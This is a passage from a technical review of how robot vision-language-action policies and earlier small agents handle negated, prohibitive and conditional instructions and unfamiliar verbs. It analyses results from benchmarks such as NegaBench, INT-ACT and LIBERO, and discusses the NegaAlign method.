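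The main comparison used 20 training objects, picture instructions and a ResNet image network, the same type Hill and colleagues had used. León and colleagues trained one agent until its performance levelled off. They regularly tested the other on six separate validation objects during training and kept the version that did best. An agent that wanders at random would score 1.

| Instructions | Version | Reliable | Deceptive |
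|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Trained until performance levelled off | 3.08 | 1.34 |
| Positive | Chosen on validation objects | 3.30 | 1.10 |
| Negated | Trained until performance levelled off | 1.18 | 1.61 |
| Negated | Chosen on validation objects | 3.09 | 1.26 |

Longer training hardly changed how well the agent followed positive instructions but removed its ability to follow negated ones. León and colleagues describe the fully trained agent as doing the opposite of what a negated instruction requires. The gap between 1.18 and 1.61 is small compared with the variation between training runs, so there is stronger evidence that the agent stopped following negated instructions than that it began doing the opposite.

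Early stopping was not enough when there were only six training objects. With negated picture instructions, the ResNet agent then scored 3.52 when the instructions were reliable and 3.49 when they were deceptive, so it was ignoring them. An agent with an image network designed to process each tile separately scored 2.20 and 0.44. It scored lower with reliable instructions, but the large gap shows that it used the instructions. León and colleagues conclude that an agent can learn negation from six examples if its image network suits the environment. Those six objects produced 42 training instructions, including positive ones and choices between two objects.

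The results weaken Hill's suggestion that an agent needs about 100 words to learn negation. They don't show that early stopping would have fixed Hill's agent, because León and colleagues did not repeat the experiment in the 3D room.

### "Avoid c until reaching p"

An agent told to reach "something different from copper" may still pass over copper on the way. *In a Nutshell, the Human Asked for This* (León, Shanahan and Belardinelli, 2021) studied a stricter form of negation, such as "avoid grass until you reach an axe". This is written −c U +p, where U stands for "until". An agent satisfies it by reaching p without touching c at any step before then. Reaching p corresponds to the goal G, and staying off c corresponds to the constraint C.

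The reward was less strict than the definition, because an agent that crossed the grass was penalized but could still finish the task. The agent received 1 for reaching p, lost 1 for each step on c, and lost 0.05 for any other step. If later rewards count as much as immediate ones, avoiding a single forbidden tile is worth a detour of up to 19 extra steps.

León and colleagues tested whether agents used the "avoid" part of an instruction. They scored every trial on the full task, reaching p while avoiding c, but gave the agent either the full instruction, only the goal, or a false instruction to move through c on the way to p. All the objects were new, and an agent moving at random would score 12.5.

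| Network | Full instruction | Goal only | Told to move through c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 44.6 | 20.3 | 8.7 |
| Simple network with a goal channel | 70.6 | 18.0 | 11.0 |
| PrediNet | 17.5 | 19.9 | 8.2 |
| PrediNet with a goal channel | 43.6 | 17.5 | 8.4 |

PrediNet is a network designed to represent relations between objects. The goal channel combines the instruction and the scene into a compact description of the current goal, while another part of the network processes the scene without the instruction.

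The simple network did much better when told what to avoid, so it had learned to apply "avoid" to new objects. PrediNet without a goal channel did no better with that information. Yet the false instruction lowered its score below chance, which suggests it could follow an instruction to go through a new object but not one to avoid it. Adding the goal channel fixed this.

These agents trained on at least 200,000 different tasks, with an explicit plus or minus sign before every object. So small networks can learn a negation that applies throughout a trial, but they did so under much more favourable conditions than a typical set of robot demonstrations provides.

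### From small agents to pretrained backbones

The small agents show that an agent can perform perfectly on the negations it was trained on without learning a general rule. The same could happen in a VLA. NegaBench contains 13 negated instructions, so a policy fine-tuned and tested on those 13 could succeed by memorising which behaviour goes with each sentence. A better test would leave some objects out of the negated training instructions but keep them in the positive ones, as Hill and colleagues did. A separate validation set would also show whether further fine-tuning was making the policy worse at negation.

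The early agents are a poor guide to how often VLAs will fail. They had to learn "not" from their own training, whereas a VLA's pretrained backbone was trained on a vast amount of text containing it. Ordinary robot fine-tuning often includes no negated instructions, so testing a VLA on one shows whether knowledge from pretraining carries over to the robot's actions. That knowledge doesn't guarantee success. After fine-tuning on affirmative instructions alone, π0.5 succeeded in only 2.6% of NegaBench's negated trials.

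A similar error could have a different cause in a pretrained model. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that language models form an internal representation of "not Y" and suppress the representation of "Y", but that other parts of the model take shortcuts that can produce the wrong answer. A model can therefore answer wrongly even when it has a working mechanism for negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) found that the correction can be too weak, so the model still favours the original answer. If either problem carries over to a VLA, the arm could go to the excluded object even though the policy had never learned "not copper" as a name.

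The experiments with small agents also leave out instructions that only forbid something. In every trial, the agent had an object to reach, so holding still was never the right response.

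## Negated instructions given to current policies

Four tasks in INT-ACT add "not" or "don't" to an ordinary instruction. With this edit, the intention rate of the fine-tuned π0 fell from 95.9% to 71.9%, and its success rate from 46.5% to 22.2%. Fang and colleagues also tested a version of π0 they had fine-tuned on paraphrased instructions.

| Policy | Intention before | Intention after | Success before | Success after |
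|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, fine-tuned | 95.9% | 71.9% | 46.5% | 22.2% |
| π0, fine-tuned on paraphrases | 96.9% | 78.1% | 55.2% | 33.0% |
| π0, "scratch" | 91.4% | 79.9% | 63.2% | 39.2% |
| Magma | 96.6% | 79.2% | 27.7% | 14.2% |
| SpatialVLA | 100% | 71.9% | 22.9% | 22.9% |

Paraphrase training kept the intention rate at 98.6% when instructions used unusual verbs, but it protected the rate much less against negation. The results for individual tasks give little support to the idea that "not" makes the policies choose the wrong object, although these averages could suggest it.

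### One orange accounts for most of the lost intention

INT-ACT negates something irrelevant to the task, so the robot should act exactly as it did without the negation. The next table splits the fine-tuned π0's results by task, with the intention rate followed by the success rate in each cell. The last column covers a separate INT-ACT category, where the instruction is ordinary but extra objects lie on the table.

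| Task | Ordinary instruction | With a negation | Ordinary instruction, extra objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot on plate | 100%, 36% | 100%, 11% | 100%, 22% |
| Spoon on towel | 96%, 46% | 100%, 44% | 97%, 17% |
| Coke can on plate | 100%, 74% | 85%, 33% | 99%, 68% |
| Orange juice on plate | 88%, 31% | 3%, 0% | 1%, 0% |

The orange juice task accounts for about 21 of the 24 points of intention that π0 lost. When an orange lay near the juice carton, the arm moved a wrong object in 78% of trials even without negation, the same share as with the negated instruction. With only the carton and the plate on the table, the arm never moved a wrong object. The orange was therefore probably also on the table in the negated trials, whereas the "before" score comes from the scene without it. If so, the word "orange" in "orange juice" could have been enough to send the arm to the fruit, and the "not"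 had little effect.

The juice task accounts for most of the drop in intention in all five rows of the first table. Yet all five policies reached the carton more often with the negated instruction than with the ordinary instruction in a scene with extra objects (46% against 25% for Magma). If the two scenes are the same, the negation did not make the policies worse at choosing the object in this task, and it may have helped a little.

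In the other three tasks, π0 still reached the right object in 95% of negated trials, but its success rate fell from 52% to 29%. Similarly, when Kurihara and Sunamoto replaced the name of a landmark in GR00T's instructions, the arm often went to the right bowl but then failed to finish the task. Apparently, an unfamiliar sentence can disturb the movement even after the policy has chosen its object.

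The can task is the most likely case of the sentence itself affecting the policy's choice, because extra objects alone left the intention rate at 99%. Even there, the word "not" may not be responsible, because a sentence that negates an irrelevant object also has to name it. If the instruction were "put the can on the plate, not the sponge", a keyword-triggered policy would receive the names of both the can and the sponge and might respond to either. "Put the can on the plate next to the sponge" would add the same noun without a negation. If the two sentences lowered the success rate equally, the added noun or the extra length would explain the loss. INT-ACT has no such control, so its scores show that these sentences disrupt policies but not that negation is the cause.

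### NegaBench: exclusions that a policy can't skip

In Li, Sun and colleagues' NegaBench, the correct action depends on the negation in the instruction. The benchmark has ten scenarios for a simulated two-armed robot, two for each of five kinds of exclusion: an object, an attribute such as a colour, a comparison such as "the nearest one", a destination, and a combination of these.

The policies learn from 1,560 demonstrations with affirmative instructions, which cover both the behaviour that a negated instruction excludes and the behaviour it permits. A policy told to "pick up the drink that is not red" has already been trained to pick up both the red drink and the green one, so a failure is hard to attribute to a missing skill. Each instruction gets 100 trials, and a scripted program first solves every layout to confirm that the task is possible.

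After training on the affirmative demonstrations alone, π0.5 succeeded in 92.77% of affirmative trials and 2.60% of negated ones. The corresponding rates were 71.09% and 1.05% for GR00T, and 68.20% and 15.40% for π0. APT, a VLA whose training is meant to preserve more of the backbone's knowledge, had rates of 75.46% and 8.20%, so Li and colleagues conclude that preserving this knowledge is not sufficient for following negated instructions.

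### What a policy that ignored the instruction would score

Suppose a scene offers k choices, m of them permitted, and a scene-only policy picks one at random. If it carries out its choice successfully with probability q, its expected success rate is

q × m / k

Most NegaBench scenarios have one permitted choice and one excluded choice, such as the empty cup and the full cup, so m/k is 1/2. It is 2/3 when the instruction excludes one of three foods, and 1/4 in the scenario with two bottles and two plates. The table shows the average m/k for each category beside the measured rates, with the affirmative rate first and the negated rate second.

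| Kind of exclusion | Random choice, perfect skill | π0.5 | π0 | GR00T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 58% | 91.6%, 3.5% | 30.8%, 14.8% | 60.1%, 1.3% |
| Attribute | 50% | 88.0%, 0.5% | 58.5%, 44.0% | 63.8%, 0.0% |
| Comparison | 50% | 89.0%, 7.0% | 75.5%, 18.0% | 70.0%, 4.0% |
| Destination | 50% | 96.0%, 0.0% | 96.3%, 0.0% | 75.0%, 0.0% |
| Combination | 38% | 99.3%, 2.0% | 80.0%, 0.3% | 86.6%, 0.0% |
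| All ten scenarios | 49% | 92.8%, 2.6% | 68.2%, 15.4% | 71.1%, 1.1% |

π0.5 succeeded 2.6% of the time. Given its motor skill, it would have succeeded about 46% of the time by choosing at random, so its choices can't have been random.

Instead of choosing at random, a scene-only policy might always go for the same object and score zero whenever that object is excluded. Two combination scenarios rule this out for π0.5. In one, the robot has to pick up a dumbbell that is "not the red one and not the biggest one" in some trials and "not the black one and not the smallest one" in others. A policy that always took the red dumbbell would fail every trial with the first instruction and pass every trial with the second. Whichever dumbbell it preferred, it would average 50% if it never dropped anything. π0.5 scored at most 4% in either scenario.

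The food scenario gives a similar bound. One instruction excludes the chips and another excludes the fries. If a scene-only policy puts the hamburger on the plate with probability h, its average success rate over the two instructions is (1 + h)/2, which is at least 50%. π0.5 scored at most 5% in either object scenario, so the words must have affected what it did.

### Why scores near zero point to the excluded word

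A policy that responds to keywords would produce these scores, because "the drink that is not red" contains "red" but not "green". It can still score high on affirmative instructions, because they name the drink it should fetch.

A policy may be responding to more than the word "red". Deleting "not" from "pick up the drink that is not red" gives the exact training instruction for the excluded drink. A policy that matched whole sentences to the most similar training sentence would therefore make the same error as one that reacted to "red". NegaBench can't distinguish between these explanations, but in both cases the policy ignores the meaning of "not".

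A score of zero could also come from an arm that freezes or wanders when it receives an unfamiliar sentence. Li and colleagues show example trials in which π0.5 takes the excluded object, but they don't count how often this happened and how often the arm achieved nothing. Recording which object the arm touched in every trial, as INT-ACT does, would distinguish the two. Keyword triggering is the best explanation for the near-zero scores, but no one has yet confirmed it this way.

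### π0 and the 44%

π0's 44.0% on attributes doesn't fit a policy that reliably fetches whatever the instruction names. It also isn't good evidence that π0 understood "not", because π0 succeeded in only 58.5% of the affirmative trials in the same scenes.

The two attribute scenarios suggest a simpler explanation. Suppose π0 ignores "not" and goes for the named option with probability p, and otherwise for the other option. If it completes a fraction q of its attempts at either option, the affirmative success rate should be qp and the negated rate q(1 − p). The two rates should then sum to q, which can't exceed 100%.

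The affirmative and negated rates were 65% and 36% in one scenario, and 52% and 52% in the other. Each pair adds up to 100% within sampling error, as it would if π0 nearly always picked something up and often picked the wrong thing. The 52% rates are about what choosing between two cups at random would produce. π0 may have had trouble seeing which cup was full, since even training with negated demonstrations raised its affirmative rate in that scenario only to 57.5%.

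π0.5 failed differently in the same scenario. It succeeded in 77% of affirmative trials and none of the negated ones. Its errors in the affirmative trials must therefore have been mostly failed attempts at the right object, because a policy that often took the wrong one would sometimes have obeyed the negated instruction by accident.

### Five instructions on a physical arm

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with π0.5 on an xArm, a single industrial-style arm. They trained the policy on 500 affirmative demonstrations of ten household tasks. It then succeeded in 229 of 250 affirmative trials (91.6%) and 31 of 250 negated ones (12.4%).

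| Negated instruction, shortened | Permitted task named directly | Excluded task named directly | Negated instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bowl into the microwave, except the steel one | 24 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 0 of 50 |
| Put everything into the cabinet except the diamond | 22 of 25 | 23 of 25 | 1 of 50 |
| Put the clothes in the basket, but not the socks | 23 of 25 | 23 of 25 | 4 of 50 |
| Put meat and vegetables on the plates without mixing them | 22 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 9 of 50 |
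| Hand over a piece of tableware, but not the knife | 24 of 25 | 19 of 25 | 17 of 50 |

The microwave result is the clearest. The arm could handle either bowl when told which one to use, but it never succeeded when the instruction excluded the steel one, although choosing at random would have succeeded about 25 times. The diamond result is harder to interpret because a policy that ignored "except the diamond" and cleared the whole table would fail every time, and so would one that responded to the word "diamond". The knife result falls between zero and the 25 successes expected by chance, so the choice may have been nearly random in some trials.

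### Demonstrations of the negated instructions

The most direct remedy is to train on examples of the right behaviour. Li and colleagues added 800 demonstrations labelled with NegaBench's 13 negated instructions. They compared this with using a second model to rewrite the instruction, and with NegaAlign, their own method, which needs no new demonstrations. Each cell gives the rate for affirmative instructions, then the rate for negated ones.

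| Method | π0.5 | π0 | GR00T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative demonstrations only | 92.77%, 2.60% | 68.20%, 15.40% | 71.09%, 1.05% |
| Negated demonstrations added | 91.41%, 88.60% | 71.68%, 71.25% | 75.46%, 68.85% |
| Rewriting by a second model | 71.58%, 55.70% | not tested | not tested |
| NegaAlign | 92.51%, 88.45% | 68.41%, 63.30% | 72.89%, 57.75% |

After fine-tuning on negated demonstrations, π0.5 and π0 perform almost as well on negated instructions as on affirmative ones. The original failures were therefore not due to the tasks being too hard for the policies. However, someone has to collect demonstrations for each exclusion, and fine-tuning π0.5 this way took 180 hours.

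### Rewriting the instruction first

A system can also remove the negation before the policy receives the sentence. Li and colleagues gave the camera image and the instruction to Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, which wrote an affirmative command for π0.5. It did this again each time π0.5 had to produce a new sequence of movements.

The resulting average of 55.70% is well above 2.60% but only slightly above the 49% that random choices could reach. Rewriting worked in 94.0% of trials with attributes, where "the drink that is not red" became "the green drink", but in only 25.5% of trials with comparisons, where the model turned "not the nearest one" into "the middle cup". The model also returned one of the dumbbell instructions unchanged, with both exclusions still in it.

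When the same model rewrote affirmative instructions, π0.5's success on them fell by 21 points. Some rewrites probably specified the wrong task. Others may have been correct but unfamiliar to π0.5, which can fail when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. Li and colleagues tested only this small model. A larger one might choose the right object more often, but it would also have to phrase the request in words that the policy handles well.

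### How NegaAlign works

NegaAlign inserts small trainable layers into the backbone of an existing policy, such as π0.5, and leaves the policy's original weights unchanged. Training uses camera images from the existing affirmative demonstrations but doesn't need recorded movements as targets.

1. **Link the instructions.** For each negated instruction ℓⁿ, the researchers write down the affirmative instructions that satisfy it and one, ℓᵉ, that describes the excluded behaviour. For "place any food except the chips on the plate", the permitted instructions name the hamburger and the fries, and ℓᵉ names the chips.
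2. **Show the same picture under different instructions.** The program picks a permitted instruction ℓᵃ and a camera image from one of its demonstrations. A frozen copy of the backbone, without the new layers, processes the image with ℓᵃ and with ℓᵉ. The modified backbone processes it with ℓᵃ and with ℓⁿ.
3. **Find the permitted content.** Each new layer compresses the instruction into a content code c of 224 numbers and a polarity code of 32 numbers. A small network converts c into a new code r. Training makes 1 − cos(r, cᵃ) small, where cᵃ is the content code of the permitted instruction. In this way, the layer learns to turn the content of "any food except the chips" into that of "the hamburger" or "the fries".
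4. **Change only negated sentences.** The polarity code determines a gate g between 0 and 1, which training pushes towards 0 for affirmative sentences and 1 for negated ones. The layer then replaces each instruction token's representation h with h + gΔh, where Δh depends on the difference r − c. When g is 0, the sentence passes through untouched.
5. **Correct the representation of the image.** The program finds the image patches whose representations differ most between the frozen copy's two runs, which tend to lie on the objects that matter. At those patches, training pulls the modified backbone's representation under ℓⁿ towards the frozen copy's representation under ℓᵃ.

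After training, the policy no longer needs the frozen copy or the list of linked instructions. It receives only the user's sentence, and the gate controls how much that sentence is altered.

The new layers have 11.6 million parameters, compared with 3.7 billion in the whole policy, and took 4.6 hours to train. Without the last step, π0.5's success rate on negated instructions was only 21.35%, probably because the instruction affects the arm mainly through the way the backbone represents the image. Without the gate, the success rate on negated instructions was still 86.65%, but the rate on affirmative ones fell to 40.52% because the layers also altered sentences that needed no change.

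On the xArm, NegaAlign raised the number of successful negated trials from 31 to 222 out of 250 (88.8%), and affirmative success stayed at 90.8%. The arm still put the steel bowl in the microwave in 23 of 25 trials when told to, so it had not simply learned to avoid the excluded objects.

### Tests beyond the training sentences

All of these scores come from negated instructions that were also used in NegaAlign's training, 13 in simulation and five on the xArm. Li and colleagues aim to adapt a policy to "a given set of target negated instructions", and the experiments support that aim but don't show how the policy would respond to new negated instructions.

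As with negated demonstrations, memorising the pairs could be enough. The third training step links each negated sentence to a permitted one, and a table with 13 entries would do this as well as a rule about "not".

There is some evidence that the gate generalises beyond the instructions used to train it, which were only the permitted affirmative instructions and the negated ones. On the xArm, the new layers first received affirmative instructions such as "put the stainless-steel bowl into the microwave" during the test. The arm carried out the five instructions of this kind in 109 of 125 trials, compared with 114 before NegaAlign. The gate must usually have classified them as affirmative, because otherwise the layers would have changed the task. Recognising a new affirmative instruction is much easier than working out what a new exclusion permits.

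NegaBench's food scenario could provide a harder test using the same objects and skills. Its training sentences exclude the chips and the fries but never the hamburger, so the hamburger is a permitted choice in both cases. The benchmark does not include the instruction "place any food except the hamburger on the plate". A policy that had learned to exclude the named food should respond by choosing the chips or the fries, but one that had memorised the usual response to "any food except" might well choose the hamburger. "Pick up the drink that is not green", which is also absent from the benchmark, would test the colours in the same way.

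### Telling a policy not to do a task

An instruction that only forbids something can't be fixed by finding the permitted object, because there may be nothing for the robot to do. *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026) tested this case by giving negated LIBERO-Goal instructions to a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on that suite's ten tasks. None of the ten training instructions contains a negation.

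| Phrase used | OpenVLA did the forbidden task |
|---|---|
| "not" | 27 of 30 trials |
| "do not" | 27 of 30 trials |
| "don't" | 12 of 20 trials |
| "never" | 13 of 20 trials |
| "you must not" | 16 of 20 trials |

In total, the robot did what the instruction forbade in 95 of 120 trials (79%). A policy that ignored the instruction and picked one of the ten tasks at random would do the forbidden one about 10% of the time. Naming a task to forbid it therefore made the robot far more likely to do it, as would be expected if the policy responded to keywords.

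The robot did the forbidden task less often when the instruction included "don't" or "never", but when it didn't complete the task, it may have failed rather than obeyed. Comparing the same cases with and without the negation is a fairer measure. Over 92 such pairs, negation changed the rate at which OpenVLA did the task by −5 percentage points (95% interval −14 to +3). The data are compatible with no effect and rule out a large one.

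The test covers one policy, and every instruction in it forbids a whole task. None restricts how a task is done, as in "put the bowl on the plate but don't touch the bottle". To follow that instruction, a policy has to avoid the bottle throughout the task, whereas it can obey a ban on the whole task by staying still.

*STAGE* (2026) found a similar result with an older policy, Octo, and a broader set of wordings. It turned 200 ordinary commands into 800 prohibited ones, using forms with "do not", "avoid", "leave alone" and "except". Octo still acted on about 70% of them. A simple yes-or-no filter let most of them through, but a filter that used a structured description of each command blocked all 800. This perfect score may not carry over to freer language, because the commands were a controlled set. Still, it suggests that a separate component can recognise prohibitions that a policy fails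 to follow.

### A condition in front of the instruction

Jang and colleagues tested six LIBERO policies on instructions that began with "if no task is given do not move", using 200 starting positions for each kind of instruction. If this prefix is followed by no text, by "do something" or by "xxx", the robot should stay still. If it is followed by "put the bowl on the plate", a task has been given, so the robot should do it.

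The prefix never kept a robot still. With the official GR00T, FastWAM and Evo-1 (a small VLA), it increased the number of unrequested tasks the robot completed. With five of the six policies, it changed which of these tasks the robot did. Jang and colleagues conclude that the policies treated the prefix as content that selects a task, not as a condition on whether to act.

The results with ordinary instructions show how differently the same sentence can affect different policies:

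| Policy | Success without the prefix | Success with the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| GR00T, official | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| GR00T, fine-tuned by the team | 92.5% | 88.0% |
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 82.0% |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 80.0% |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 1.0% |

π0.5's unchanged score is correct behaviour, but since π0.5 also moved when no task followed the prefix, it can't be credited with understanding the condition. SmolVLA almost stopped completing tasks, which a careless test could mistake for obedience. With the prefix alone, it touched nothing in 30% of trials, up from 0.5% with an empty instruction. In all of those trials, the arm still moved at least 5 centimetres.

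Jang and colleagues tried only one phrasing, and another might have had a different effect. The condition also requires the policy to judge whether the remaining words describe a task, so the experiment can't show whether the "if" or the "not" caused more difficulty. OpenVLA's failures with "do not" suggest that removing the "if" would not have been enough.

### The missing examples of holding still

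Robot training data contain almost no examples in which the correct response to an instruction is to stay still. Each demonstration starts with a task and ends when the robot has completed it, and some developers also delete the moments when the arm doesn't move. Behavioural cloning therefore trains the policy to reproduce a movement whatever the instruction.

Jang and colleagues fine-tuned GR00T on 200 LIBERO-Goal demonstrations. In 15% of training samples, on average, they replaced the instruction with an empty string, a neutral sentence or random letters, and set the target action to zero movement. They trained three versions this way, which differed only in the random seed, and a control without the replacements.

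Some of the results were excellent. In 1,800 trials where the instruction was blank, "do something" or "xxx", none of the three versions completed a task, while the control completed one in 60.5% to 63.0% of trials. With the three versions, the arm touched nothing in at least 98% of these trials. They still succeeded in 91.5% to 95.0% of trials with ordinary instructions, close to the control's 92.5%.

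The arm stayed in place less reliably. The table shows how often it stayed within 5 centimetres of its starting position without touching anything or completing a task. The ranges also cover six neutral sentences that were not in the training data, such as "the sky is blue".

| Training seed | Robot stayed still | Typical largest drift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5–100% | 2.6–3.4 cm |
| 1 | 1.0–57.0% | 4.8–8.1 cm |
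| 2 | 25.0–81.0% | 4.3–5.4 cm |

The policies had learned to output very small movements instead of none, and these added up over 300 steps. The 5-centimetre limit makes the seeds look more different than they are, because their typical drifts lie just below or just above it. In either case the arm fails to hold still, which matters if it is drifting towards a person's hand.

The policies failed more seriously when instructions looked like tasks. When an instruction named an object that wasn't in the scene, all three versions always started moving, and they completed some other task in 66% to 70% of trials, compared with 63.5% for the control. The policies had learned to stay still for text that doesn't look like a command, but not to judge whether a command made sense in the scene. Instructions to perform impossible actions had also failed to stop the two ordinary GR00T policies.

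None of the added examples was a prohibition, and Jang and colleagues did not test any prohibitions on these versions. "Do not pick up the cup" looks much more like a task than "the sky is blue", so there is little reason to expect these versions to obey it. Adding prohibitions to the training data could help, but as with NegaAlign, it would be unclear whether the policy had learned a rule about "not" or a list of sentences that call for no movement.

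### Stopping after the task has begun

A policy that reliably avoids starting a forbidden task may still continue one that is already under way. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026), the original policy began a prohibited task, and a policy trained to suppress that task then took over. When the task was turning on a stove, some of the trained policies never did it if they controlled the arm from the start. The same policies turned the stove on in nearly every trial when they took over early in the movement, and in every trial when they took over halfway.

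This may have happened because the trained policies linked the prohibition to the arm's starting position. When the gripper is already at the knob, the camera image resembles the middle of a stove demonstration, where the arm usually turns the knob next. If so, the examples in which the arm stays motionless need to include scenes where a task is already under way.

Stopping at that point can do damage. Some of the trained policies left the forbidden task unfinished but dropped the bottle they were holding. Zero arm movement is therefore an incomplete target for "stop", because the policy also has to keep the gripper closed or put the object down somewhere safe before letting go.

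## Opposite, unfamiliar and impossible verbs

Negation keeps the verb but rules out the action. Replacing the verb, as in "close the drawer" for "open the drawer", changes the action but not the object, so a robot can reach for the correct object and still perform the wrong action on it.

### Four kinds of new verb

| New verb | Training instructions | Test instruction | What success would show |
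|---|---|---|---|
| New word for a trained action | "push the cup" | "shove the cup" | The unfamiliar word doesn't disrupt the policy |
| Opposite of a trained action | "open the drawer" | "close the drawer" | The verb determines which way the arm moves |
| Trained action on an object it was never paired with | "push the cup", "lift the bowl" | "lift the cup" | The policy can combine a verb and a noun that it learned separately |
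| Action never trained | "put the spoon on the towel" | "stir the soup with the spoon" | Knowledge of the verb from outside the robot data affects the movement |

A policy that reacts only to the word "cup" would pass the test with "Shove the cup", because the instruction is an ordinary paraphrase. In the other three rows the old behaviour is wrong, so the policy has to respond to the verb.

A policy learns its movements from demonstrations, so it can't be expected to stir well if none of them showed stirring. A fair test therefore considers what the arm does when asked to stir. It might attempt the action by dipping the spoon in the soup and moving it clumsily, refuse by staying still, or repeat a familiar action, such as putting the spoon on the towel. All three score zero on success, but only the last suggests that the policy ignored the verb.

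The intention rate is not much help in distinguishing opposite verbs, because an arm approaches a half-open drawer whether it is about to open it or close it. To tell the two apart, researchers have to record what happens after the approach, such as the direction of the movement.

### Why the verb is often redundant

If a robot's training data only show someone turning a stove on, the word "stove" is enough to identify the action. LIBERO-Goal is close to this extreme. Its ten instructions use only the verbs "put", "open", "push" and "turn on", and each has a different combination of nouns, so the nouns alone distinguish all ten tasks. Seven of the instructions contain "put", so the verbs are not enough to tell the tasks apart.

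The earlier bound on what an instruction can add to the camera view also applies to a single word. Let w be the verb, n the rest of the instruction, v the view and a the action. Then

I(a; w | v, n) ≤ H(w | v, n)

On LIBERO-Goal the right-hand side is zero, because the other words already determine the verb. A policy that ignores verbs can therefore fit the demonstrations as well as one that uses them. This may help explain why new verbs reduce policies' performance less than new object names do in *LIBERO-Para*.

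### Crossing verbs and objects

Suppose a cup and a bowl stand on a table, and the training data contain only "push the cup" and "lift the bowl". Either word is enough to select the behaviour. New combinations of the same words reveal which one the policy uses:

| Instruction | Uses only the noun | Uses only the verb | Uses both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "push the cup" (trained) | pushes cup | pushes cup | pushes cup |
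| "lift the bowl" (trained) | lifts bowl | lifts bowl | lifts bowl |
| "lift the cup" (new) | pushes cup | lifts bowl | lifts cup |
| "push the bowl" (new) | lifts bowl | pushes cup | pushes bowl |

Training on all four combinations in the same scene removes the shortcut. "Cup" then goes with pushing half the time and lifting half the time. A policy that uses only the noun or only the verb can be right in at most half the trials.

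A policy could still memorise the four sentences, so the test should include combinations that training left out. Two verbs and two objects are too few, because if "lift the bowl" is left out, the bowl is only ever pushed in training, and the noun alone again determines the action. With three verbs and three objects, researchers can train six combinations and hold back three, so that every object still appears with two verbs and every verb with two objects.

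Hill and colleagues trained small agents that could lift objects they had only learned to find, so a learned policy can recombine skills in this way. The motor skill may carry over less easily in VLAs. A grip that works on a bowl's rim may fail on a cup, which is another reason to record whether the arm tried to lift the cup.

### Unusual verbs in INT-ACT

In INT-ACT's four verb-wording tasks, Fang and colleagues replaced the usual verb with an expression that is less frequent in the Bridge data.

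| Policy | Intention before | Intention after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialVLA | 100% | 52.1% | 39.6% | 29.2% |
| Magma | 96.5% | 90.6% | 29.2% | 27.1% |
| π0, "scratch" | 100% | 99.3% | 68.1% | 58.0% |
| π0, fine-tuned | 99.0% | 88.9% | 47.6% | 38.5% |
| π0, fine-tuned on paraphrases | 98.6% | 98.6% | 56.6% | 45.1% |

SpatialVLA's intention rate fell by nearly half, but the drop varied widely by object. With the new wording, the arm approached the carrot in 4% of trials and the spoon in 17%, down from 100% for both. It still approached the block in 88% of trials and the eggplant in all of them, and its success rate on the eggplant task stayed at 96%.

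SpatialVLA doesn't seem to have fallen back on a familiar behaviour when it failed the carrot and spoon tasks. The arm never moved a wrong object and rarely came near the right one. A policy that responded only to the noun, or only to the scene, would still have gone to the carrot. The unfamiliar verb, or the unfamiliar sentence as a whole, must have disrupted SpatialVLA's behaviour. This shows that the policy was sensitive to the wording, but not that it had understood the usual verb.

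Paraphrase training affected π0 differently. The arm went to the right object as often as before, but the success rate fell by 11.5 points. Most of this loss came from the spoon task, where the rate of grasping the spoon fell only from 69% to 65%, but the rate of getting it onto the towel fell from 60% to 26%. The new wording apparently disrupted placing more than grasping. The "scratch" version's grasp rate also fell only slightly, from 87.2% to 84.7%, while its success rate fell by 10 points.

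### New verbs on a physical arm

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes rewording an instruction from changing the action it requires. It calls a change "semantic" if the instruction differs and "behavioural" if an expert would have to act differently. Replacing "put" with "lift and place" is only semantic, but replacing "pick" with "rotate" is both.

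Their real-robot benchmark, BridgeV2-★, uses a rebuilt sink scene from the Bridge dataset. Of its four original tasks, the carrot and knife tasks share one starting layout and the pot and plate tasks share another, so the policy needs the instruction to tell which task in a pair to do. The team collected 10 demonstrations each for the carrot and knife tasks and 50 each for the other two. They mixed these with the Bridge data to fine-tune OpenVLA, the smaller, related MiniVLA, and a reimplementation of π0. Each policy then attempted every instruction five times, with at most 100 steps per attempt.

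| Instruction | Change | OpenVLA | MiniVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "put carrot on plate" | None | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| "lift carrot and place on plate" | Wording | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| "put knife on plate" | None | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| "lift knife and place on plate" | Wording | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| "rotate knife clockwise" | Action | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
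| "flip pot upright which is in sink" | None | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| "lift pot upright and place in sink" | Wording | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| "move pot to the left side of the sink" | Action | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| "put plate in sink" | None | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| "lift plate and place in sink" | Wording | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Five attempts are too few to compare individual policies, but some of the totals differ widely. "Lift and place" made almost no difference to the carrot and knife tasks (25 successes in 30 trials, compared with 27), but it reduced successes on the plate task from 11 in 15 to none. The pot result is harder to interpret, because lifting and placing a pot is not quite the same action as flipping it upright.

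The two pairs of tasks differ in how much the policies could have learned about them from other data. Before fine-tuning on this scene, the released OpenVLA could do the carrot and knife tasks fairly reliably, but it rarely managed the pot task and couldn't do the plate task at all. The policies therefore probably learned the plate task mostly from 50 demonstrations that all carried the same sentence, which may have tied the movement to that sentence. Gao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

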